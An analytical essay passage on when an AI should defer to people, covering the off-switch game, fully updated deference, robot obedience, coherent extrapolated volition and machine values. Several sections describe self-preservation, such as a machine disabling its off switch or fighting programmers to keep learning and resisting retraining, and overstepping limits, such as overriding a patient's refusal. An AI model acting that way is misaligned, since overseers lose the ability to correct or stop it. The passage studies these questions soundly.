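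### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can go ahead without permission, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell the person its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her but isn't sure how much the plan is worth to her. She knows, although she couldn't write all her values down for it.

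If she never makes mistakes, the robot can't do better than to ask her before acting. Say the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her. Going ahead without asking yields 0 on average, and so does switching off. Asking yields 5 on average, because she approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that learning something for free can't make a rational decision worse. Asking helps unless the robot already knows whether the plan is good or bad.

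The robot also has to treat her decision as evidence about whether its plan is good. Lightning could switch the robot off too, but it is as likely to strike when the plan is good as when it is bad, so the robot has good reason to protect itself from lightning. If it thinks people's objections are equally uninformative, it has the same reason to stop people from switching it off.

### A person who makes mistakes

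Real people make mistakes, and sometimes they are such poor judges that a robot shouldn't ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

A simple version of the game shows when deferring is worth it. A plan is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. Stopping is worth 0. The person judges the plan wrongly with probability e, whether it is good or bad.

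value of acting alone = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of asking = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Asking is better exactly when the person's chance of being wrong, e, is less than the machine's chance of being wrong if it goes ahead, 1 − p. Suppose a person errs 30% of the time. If the machine is 60% confident in its plan, asking her yields 3 and acting alone yields 2. If it is 95% confident, asking yields 6.5 and acting alone yields 9.

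Fickleness therefore weakens the case for deference without removing it, and whether a machine should defer also depends on how confident it is. On the hardest kidney choices, people departed from their usual answer about a fifth of the time. If all those departures were mistakes and all the usual answers were right, a machine should have asked such people whenever it was less than 80% confident. The usual answers could also be wrong, since a person can be consistently mistaken. Only someone who answers completely at random is never worth asking. This example uses just two numbers, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes *The Off-Switch Game* to allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot will do.

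The equal stakes are misleading for surgery. Suppose the operation would still gain Ruth 10 points if it went well but lose her 100 if it went badly. At 95% confidence, acting alone now yields an expected 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, while asking yields 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 5.15. So the machine should ask the same unreliable person, because her veto sometimes prevents the 100-point loss.

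In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which further strengthens the case for asking them. By their formula, someone who errs 30% of the time when 10 points are at stake would approve a 100-point loss about once in 5,000 times. That is surely too optimistic about real people, who may not foresee the loss.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. If it is right 95% of the time but they set its estimate of its own accuracy at 60%, it will ask the person, who errs 30% of the time, and average 6.5 instead of the 9 it would get by acting alone. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did people the most good when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to ask but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more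 actions to choose from.

### Nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's institute calls its main objection to this approach the problem of "fully updated deference". The machine in the game defers because it is unsure what people want and their answers help it find out. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. That may be fine if it has learned their values correctly. But people want an off switch mainly in case it has learned them wrongly, and even then it would have no reason to let them use it.

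A machine that anticipates this may resist earlier. Suppose it is 60% confident in its plan for Ruth, who errs 30% of the time, so asking her now yields 3 points. It expects that another month of watching her would leave it either 95% confident that the plan is good or 95% confident that it is bad. The first outcome must have a probability of about 61% to be consistent with its present 60% confidence. In that case it would go ahead, for an expected 9 points. Otherwise it would drop the plan, for 0. Waiting a month is therefore worth about 0.61 × 9 = 5.5 points, but Ruth could prevent that by switching the machine off today, so by its own estimate the machine does better if she can't reach the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might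 disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that thinks people want a universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. It could take this as a sign that it was wrong and let them, since they would then pursue whatever they really want. But it can do better by its own standards if it fights them off, learns that they prefer red paperclips to the other two, and fills the universe with those. People want none of the three, so no amount of learning will correct its mistake.

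Russell, who helped write the off-switch paper, replied in the essay that this machine is absurdly designed. He argued that a sensible one would start with a wide range of possible values and would never become certain of something completely wrong. If it ended up slightly wrong but people still got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would be far better off than through their own efforts. He added that "keep watching" is itself a plan, so the machine should ask people about that too unless it is sure they would allow it.

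Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort. He also expects that any learning rule people can now write down would give the machine values so far from human ones that pursuing them would destroy everything people care about.

According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nothing would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof gives Yudkowsky some support, because it implies that a machine with a wrong assumption about how people err could observe everything Ruth ever did and still misread her. Russell could say that a well-designed machine would remain unsure which account of her values was right. But if her answers fit every account equally well, the machine would gain nothing by asking her, and would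 do whatever scored best on average across the accounts.

### What obedience costs and what it protects

The calculation of whether to ask also assumes that the machine's estimate of its own reliability is accurate. If it estimates that it is right 95% of the time but the true figure is 60%, it will act alone and get 2, when asking would have yielded 3.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a robot can become overconfident in this way. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she values. Each time, it can obey or do what it thinks she would prefer. They proved that if she sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot of this kind does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to obey her only when her order is the best option. The more erratic she is, the more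 the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

By this measure, a robot that always obeys performs poorly, because it repeats all her mistakes. But the proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer. The robot then obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a purely obedient one.

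The best argument for deferring to Ruth may be that the machine's model of her could be missing something she cares about. Suppose the model covers her mood, her health and her fear of surgery, but not her wish to go on feeling like herself. Her refusals will then look like repeated errors to the machine. If it defers to her anyway, it protects a wish that its model leaves out.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that something is missing from its model. A robot that looks for the values that best fit a person's orders should nearly always agree with the first order, because some set of values will usually make that order the best choice. So the robot could obey every order during a trial period and check whether it would have agreed with each one had it seen no others. If it would have disagreed with many, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep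 obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this test improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

The same kind of robot doesn't need to know exactly how fickle people are. If it overestimates or underestimates how often they err, it misjudges the strength of all their preferences by the same factor, so it still ranks the options in the same order. In the model, however, a person's values never change and her mistakes follow a simple random pattern. Neither is quite true of real people, and a consistent bias could still mislead the robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

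### When each side knows something different

Ruth knows what her depression is like, while the machine has information about what happened to thousands of other patients. The original off-switch game assumes that the person has all the information the robot has, which is the opposite of what one would expect with a superintelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

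One of their examples is about deleting files. A user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values (not running it is worth 0):

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
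| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code would lose a point on average, and agree on version 2.0. This yields an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the assistant sometimes bypasses her even though she reasons perfectly and they have the same goal.

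Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. If it does ask, she can infer that the code is of the other type, which crashes one version of the system, and she knows whether she has that version. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so here less deference leaves her better off.

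Complete communication removes the need for such tricks. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, it loses nothing by leaving every decision to her. If instead she can tell the assistant everything she has seen, it never needs her permission. In this model, the more of its knowledge the machine can explain to Ruth, the less is lost by deferring to her, but a superintelligence may know a great deal that it can't explain to her.

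Garber and colleagues warn that the scores may leave out some of what a person wants, in which case the policy with the highest score may not be the best for her. Their game, like the original, has no penalty for asking questions. When the machine was 60% confident and the person erred 30% of the time, asking gained just one point. If the interruption would bother her by more than that, the machine should act without asking. A superintelligence that made thousands of small decisions a day for Ruth could hardly ask about them all.

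### Options people cannot conceive

People may be unable to judge some plans, however patiently the machine explains them. We can't give examples, because we can conceive of anything we can describe. Conitzer uses an analogy instead in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He imagines humans who exist to do what ants want, in terms the ants themselves would recognise.

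In one of his stories, the humans do only jobs that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In another, they learn about disease but may only give advice, and nobody can explain infection to an ant. In a third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. Giving humans more freedom is also dangerous. In one story they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed them on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

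In the off-switch game, a person's yes or no to a plan is worthless if the person understands the plan no better than an ant would. The machine loses the benefit of any such plan if it waits for approval, but people have no check on it otherwise.

People are better placed than ants, though. Ruth can weigh sleeping better against feeling less like herself without understanding brain circuits, and patients often agree to drugs on that basis. This works as long as she can trust the machine's description and the results matter to her in terms she already understands. Conitzer accepts that AI may never be as far above us as we are above ants, and that people might learn to understand it with help. But he doubts we can be confident of this, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

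In the last story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer wonders whether there is any fact about what ants would want in that case. If the council gave up and aimed to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

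### Overriding people for their own good

Such a council would be paternalistic, however kind it was. The arithmetic so far covers only outcomes. With equal stakes, 95% confidence and a person who errs 30% of the time, acting alone beats asking by 2.5 points. Many people would say that operating on Ruth without asking her, on that basis, wrongs her even if the operation works, because the decision was hers.

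One could try to include that wrong in the sum. Ruth would refuse if the plan was good and she misjudged it, or if it was bad and she judged it correctly, so the probability that she would refuse is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32. The machine should ask if acting against her will counts as a loss of more than 2.5 / 0.32, or about 7.8 points. That is a large loss compared with the 10 points she stands to gain, but English law seems to imply one at least that large, since it lets a capable adult refuse treatment that would save her life.

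On a stricter view, no benefit to Ruth, however large, could justify the wrong of overruling her. Her mistakes would then matter only as evidence about whether she was capable of deciding, as the toddler in the car is not. This protects her much better against a confident machine, because the machine can't justify overruling her by predicting a larger benefit. But it also means the machine must sometimes stand by while a capable adult makes herself miserable.

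In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) look for a way for AI to help people live well without blindly obeying them or being paternalistic. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think that work on AI alignment has concentrated on preventing harm, and that AI should also support human flourishing. They argue that satisfying preferences is not enough, partly because preferences are unstable and partly because people may prefer flattery to the truth. Under what they call "scaffolded autonomy", AI would act something like a good doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and guides her towards better outcomes but leaves the final choice to her.

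Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance from imposition by who sets the goals. A user might authorise a system to hold her to her long-term aims, as Alice did with her diet, or choose one that just follows instructions. Either way, the system must not decide for her what a good life is. They would also judge a system partly by whether it helps people learn to do things for themselves. They want many institutions to oversee AI and adapt it to local values, because communities disagree about what a good life is and no single company or government should set one standard for everyone.

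This is a reasonable answer to fickleness when someone has made a clear request in advance, but it doesn't settle what to do when she tries to take the request back, as Alice did. Laukkonen and colleagues leave the hardest cases open, asking when, if ever, a system may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and what should happen if its assessment of her flourishing contradicts hers. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether people would do better with such a system than with an obedient one.

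Ruth could still use the idea of authorised guidance to decide in advance how much to defer to the machine. She might let it adjust her bedtime reminders without asking, require it to ask before any change to her medication, and keep her one-month rule for surgery. Most of its questions would then be about decisions where mistakes do the most harm and are hardest to undo. The machine would sometimes have chosen better than she did, but it would have authority to act on its own judgement only where she had given it.

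## Should it follow what people would want after reflection?

Ruth's rules leave the biggest decisions to her present judgement, with a month's delay before surgery. A machine could instead work out her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and more consistent and had years to reflect. These would still come from her, but they wouldn't depend on how she had slept or how somebody had worded a form. This is the main attempt to keep human values as a machine's guide without their fickleness. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the idealised preferences are a privileged reward, except that the designers choose only a procedure and accept whatever standards it produces.

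### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that a superintelligence use models of all living people's minds to extrapolate their volitions, then act on what the results have in common.

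He wrote the definition as a kind of poem and then explained each clause. The machine must work out what people would wish if they "knew more", which corrects mistakes like Fred's. The second condition is that they "thought faster", because someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week. The third is that they were more like the people they want to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts others but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it. The last condition is that people had "grown up farther together". People don't form their views in isolation, so the machine has to predict how they would change one another's minds.

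Under the remaining clauses, the machine acts where people's extrapolated wishes are predictable and agree, and otherwise leaves their options open. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing.

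People's wishes about the procedure count too. The machine ignores any desire that a person wouldn't want counted, and it can replace the procedure if people would want that. This is meant to protect people from the mistakes of their own time. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky edited, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to value glorious death in battle. A list of today's values might look just as bad to our descendants.

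### A whim and a commitment

Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister one evening and tells the machine to delete every photograph of her sister. Ruth has also wanted for twenty years to go on feeling like herself. The machine models what she would say about both wishes in 100 variations, such as after a night's sleep, after hearing her sister's side, or after a year's thought. In 97 of them she wants to keep the photographs, and in 92 she still wants to feel like herself. The machine keeps the photographs because the order to delete them depended on the quarrel. It counts the older wish because she still holds it in nearly every variation. Yudkowsky would give the whim some weight, but not enough to delete the photographs if Ruth would predictably be horrified later.

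The method also handles other kinds of fickleness. Ruth would correct a tick in the wrong box as soon as she noticed it, and the machine would find that she has no real preference between the two makes of stimulator. If she is torn between two things she cares about, as people were in the hardest kidney choices, she might stay torn however long she thought. But even a long-held wish can disappear. If Ruth has refused surgery for years only because she wrongly thinks it would leave her unable to speak, she would stop refusing once she knew the facts.

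The machine also gains nothing by changing Ruth's mind first if it extrapolates from her mind as it was before the machine influenced her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly argues that taking a pill that makes you want to murder children wouldn't make it right to murder them. Extrapolation still leaves room for Ruth to grow, unlike simply following her initial preferences.

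Yudkowsky hoped his collective version would choose a few background rules that people could understand and leave them to run their own lives, so he didn't intend it to decide whether Ruth has surgery. He also thought that if a human helper has explained an argument and Fred still disagrees, "that settles it", because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere. He allowed that different precautions might suit machines. The case for overruling Ruth therefore depends on how much better than people a machine would be at predicting what she would conclude.

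### Leaving it to the better reasoner

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an argument for trusting the machine's prediction. As EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. Suppose Ruth and the machine each predict whether she would accept the operation after ten years of thought. She is right 60% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6)).

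This fits Yudkowsky's proposal well, because he wanted to turn "what should the machine do?" into a factual question about what people would conclude under certain conditions. But the principle concerns beliefs, so it doesn't determine which conditions to use. Ruth could accept the machine's forecast completely and still deny that a version of her ten years older should decide for her. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking too, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". That condition leaves open whether there is any moral truth to find. Deferring to the machine's beliefs also works only if it reports them honestly, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

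### Which idealised Ruth?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that nobody can choose the conditions for reflection without making a value judgement. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that the novel would do the same to him, so if his idealised self has read everything, that self is an egoist. The altruist would call this brainwashing, but the egoist would say that the book had shown him the truth.

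Ruth's operation raises the same difficulty if living with the electrodes would be a transformative experience. The Ruth who "knows more" would then already have been changed by the operation. If the machine leaves out that experience, it extrapolates a Ruth who lacks an important fact.

Letting Ruth choose the procedure herself may not help, because she may be as torn about that as about the surgery. Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, because designers need a procedure to find that self. Approval afterwards doesn't help either, as Bob's conversion showed. There is also no obvious point at which to stop reflecting. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Kanwal and Tran's test of whether a person endorses an outcome on reflection has a similar problem. It relies on her preferences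 at a chosen time, so choosing a different time can change the verdict.

An example from Arbital shows both the problem and the best reply to it. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could give him whatever he picks when he sees all three, or whatever he would enjoy most. The helper could also explain that his preferences are circular and ask what he wants now, or just let him choose. These methods may put different toppings on his pizza, but none of them will poison him.

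Carlsmith accepts this reply up to a point. Hardly any plausible version of him would spend his life eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake. A machine could therefore try several methods of idealising people and act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky would allow this if the programmers tried only a few methods, since otherwise they could keep trying until they got an answer they liked. This approach protects well against disasters but is less use to Ruth, because the results are most likely to differ when someone is torn between two things she values.

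### Would people agree?

Yudkowsky expected reflection to bring people closer together, because many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This attractive analogy doesn't show that most people would become kinder if they thought longer.

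He wrote that if 80% of people stayed selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because if he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong. The later Arbital page suggests instead that the machine go ahead only if the result is acceptable under its builders' extrapolated wishes. If it isn't, the machine would try again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If that result was unacceptable too, the machine would shut down. This check would make a cruel outcome less likely, but it gives the builders a veto and excludes some human wishes in advance.

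How people's wishes are combined can also matter more than the wishes themselves. In one scheme, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise of no hell. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the scheme. He added that people who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, weren't clever enough to carry out his proposal.

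People's extrapolated wishes don't have to agree completely. If nearly everyone would object to a machine turning them into paperclips but they would never agree about pizza, the machine can prevent the first and leave the second alone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that if the wishes had nothing in common, the machine should report failure and not force a result.

### What happens when people do reflect

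Researchers can study only short periods of reflection, not a thousand years of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the effect of reflection on people's views depended on how they reflected. People who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, which can entrench their views. But when researchers asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work, their views became less extreme. Two reasonable ways to reflect can push the same person in opposite directions, which is an everyday version of Carlsmith's problem.

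The team then ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in groups of three, who discussed work requirements for Medicaid, federal funding of public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral. Others reflected in writing on similar questions without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

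The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, as measured by an index of how well people justified their views, respected others and looked for agreement. An average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the video groups, and the advantage over unaided writing was almost as large. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for the other side. The same language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it may have favoured habits people had picked up from it. The researchers did compare its grades with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

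Chatbot users changed their opinions after reflecting, whereas the others changed theirs after the group discussion. The chatbot therefore affected when people changed their minds, but neither this nor the better discussion shows that their views became more alike. Sessions averaged 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether the new opinions lasted.

There is slightly more evidence that reflection makes preferences steadier. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer and behavioural research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs or other perspectives made their stated preferences more stable. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), a chatbot helped people think about important personal decisions without telling them what to do, which is closer to Ruth's situation. The researchers asked people how effective they found it, but someone can find a conversation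 helpful and still change her mind the next week. None of this research tests whether people would converge after far more learning and thought than anyone can do now.

### A stranger's wishes

Even if all of Ruth's idealised selves agreed, she might not recognise them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This other self can't explain the appeal to him, except to say that it's a bit like happiness, and thinks the machines probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. His other self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but he doesn't see why he should believe that.

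Yudkowsky replies that the harder a wish is to explain to the person as she is now, the less it should count, especially as a reason to do something. By this rule, the machine wouldn't build the mirrors. The warning to Carlsmith against the puppies would keep more of its weight, because it is a reason not to do something. A distant Ruth's plea for the operation could likewise be reworded as "don't leave her depressed". Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while still writing. He decided that they belonged in the world people might choose, and that putting them in the starting procedure could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

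A reader's comment on the Arbital page suggests also limiting the idealised self to the knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources. This responds to an old objection that a perfect adviser might find an ordinary life so poor that it would recommend death. In a discussion with his readers, Carlsmith accepted a similar idea of moving in small steps, each approved by the previous self. Ruth would probably trust a version of herself who had spent a week talking to former patients. But she might not trust the version who had taken a thousand such steps, even if she would have approved of each one when she reached it.

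Carlsmith thinks Ruth is free to reject the result: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you". Yudkowsky agrees that people needn't change their opinions to match their extrapolated volition, which he says has no moral authority. But Ruth's freedom to disagree makes little difference if the machine acts on the extrapolation anyway.

### Checking the answer

Nobody could check the machine's answer by repeating the calculation. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop a disaster but not steer the future towards his own wishes. However, he might also stop something good. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. If the judge relies on his present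 values, he might veto the moral progress that the machine was supposed to find, but if he ignores them, he might approve a catastrophe.

Designers could at least test the machine on reflection that people really carry out. It could predict what Ruth will think after a month of reading and talking to patients, and they could compare its prediction with what she then says. Many correct predictions would be good evidence that its short extrapolations are reliable, but much weaker evidence for its long ones. Idealising Ruth takes more than predicting her, because the machine also has to identify which of her choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do this from her behaviour alone.

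### When to attempt it

Yudkowsky came to think that nobody should attempt this with their first superintelligence. According to Arbital, his proposal is meant for people who are already extremely confident that they can give a machine a very complicated goal. The machine would have to act on its own without a fixed end point, and even "know more" is hard to define without value judgements. The page recommends first building an AI for a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and perhaps attempting the full proposal with the second AI. The 2023 note adds that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try it at all, even after a long time to think.

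A more modest option is to give people the time and means to reflect for themselves. This was part of Yudkowsky's aim in 2004. He hoped a machine would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he thought people should work out their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated selves for the answers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes "AI reflectors", which would help people form considered views and then combine these into a shared statement. Its open questions include how to prompt reflection without pushing people towards a particular view.

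Ruth could spend the month before any surgery this way. The machine could ask what she knows about the operation and what she is assuming, put her in touch with patients who were glad they had it and patients who weren't, and ask how someone like her might reasonably decide the other way. She would learn far less than her idealised self. But she would have actually reached the conclusion herself, so nobody would have to take the machine's word for it.

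## Should it have values of its own?

A machine could help Ruth reflect for a month, hear her refuse the electrodes again, and still think she was wrong. It would have to accept her refusal if it followed her present or considered judgement, but not if it acted on values of its own. Some philosophers think independent values would be safer than they sound, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right. AI companies also have to decide how much their models should act on their own judgement.

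### Keeping a goal and being right to keep it

Bostrom expects nearly any capable agent to protect its final goals, like the father who refuses a pill that would stop him loving his children. A machine built to raise Ruth's average mood would therefore have a reason to resist if its makers tried to retrain it to care about her independence instead.

This argument predicts what a machine would do, and it applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It gives no reason to think that the machine should keep its goals, or that anyone should let it. But it matters to designers, because a mistake in a machine's first goals could become permanent.

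The argument also assumes that the machine has a definite goal to protect. A machine that is still working out what its goal amounts to may have a reason to keep thinking about it.

### Reasoning about final goals

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that this kind of thinking could make a machine ethical. He starts by pointing out that any interesting goal is hard to write down. The programmers of a paperclip maximiser would have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether anything is still a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. They can't settle every such question in advance, and happiness is harder to define than a paperclip. So the machine will have to learn its final goal.

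Petersen argues that a machine could correct its final goal by testing for coherence, or how well its goals and beliefs fit together. A machine can learn that mining ore is useful by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. Correcting the final goal seems harder, because any further standard used to judge it would then be the machine's real final goal. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can still rule goals out. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to change. People also seem to reason about final goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer over money, we think his goals have improved.

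Petersen then extends coherence over time, using the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Her character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks a coherent agent would avoid such plans and cooperate with its later selves.

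For software, it is unclear where a "later self" ends and somebody else begins. A program can copy itself, swap memories with another program, or write its successor. Petersen thinks such a machine would see that it was continuing plans that others had begun. Those others include its human designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that hold paper. The designers' goals are connected in the same way to other people's. If the machine tried to make all these goals fit together, it would be doing something very close to ethics.

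The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to designers. A machine needs its successors to share its goals because otherwise they won't achieve them. It has no such need to share its designers' goals, and it could know what people want without caring about it. Petersen mentions an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes that a machine's beliefs about the blurred boundaries between persons would rule out such an aim. But a machine could accept those beliefs and still want everyone to suffer.

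Petersen estimates that there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. A six-step argument would have roughly the same chance of being right if each step were 82% likely given the ones before it (0.82^6 ≈ 0.30). He admits that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly described paperclip. He presents the estimate as a reason to reconsider how much to spend on AI safety, but still recommends great caution.

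Even if he is right, Ruth may not get her way. The machine would look for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals, and her wish to be left alone would be one of billions.

### Moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a superintelligence might discover moral truths that people have missed, and these truths wouldn't change with Ruth's mood or the wording of a form. Bostrom discusses a design in which the machine learns what moral words mean, finds out what is right, and does it. This design wouldn't rely on human nature, which he thinks might fall short even after idealisation, because moral goodness might be "more like a precious metal than an abundant element in human nature".

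Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, doubts that the design would avoid human faults. The machine would probably have to learn moral concepts from the way people use them, and people disagree about which acts are wrong and what makes them wrong. It could therefore learn from us the same faults that the design was supposed to bypass.

A realist can reply that pupils surpass their teachers, as when a mathematician learns from people who make mistakes and goes on to prove things they never knew. But other people can check a proof. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields such as mathematics, which have objective criteria for success, but can't by itself settle which ethical trade-offs to make. Even if there is a right trade-off, as a realist may insist, people would still need a way to tell whether the machine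 had found it.

This is hardest when the machine's conclusion is surprising. Suppose people think a machine's values are equally likely to be sound or flawed. They expect a sound machine to contradict one of their firmest moral convictions in 1% of cases, and a flawed machine to do so in 20%. The machine then concludes that surgeons must operate on Ruth by force. If that contradicts one of those convictions, the chance that its values are sound drops from 50% to about 5%. I made these numbers up, but a sound machine's discoveries would be hardest to trust where people were most mistaken.

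The machine could try to convince people with arguments. If people could follow the arguments and found them good, they could act on their own judgement, and the machine would need no authority to overrule them. If they couldn't follow the arguments, they would have to trust the machine's values without being able to check them.

### A machine that loves people

Prinzing would rather instruct the machine to love humanity. He means the love between close friends and relatives, and the compassion people feel for someone in distress. In research he cites, people found it contradictory to say that one person loved another but wasn't invested in the other's well-being for that person's own sake. A machine that loved Ruth in this sense would care about her directly, instead of treating her approval as a score.

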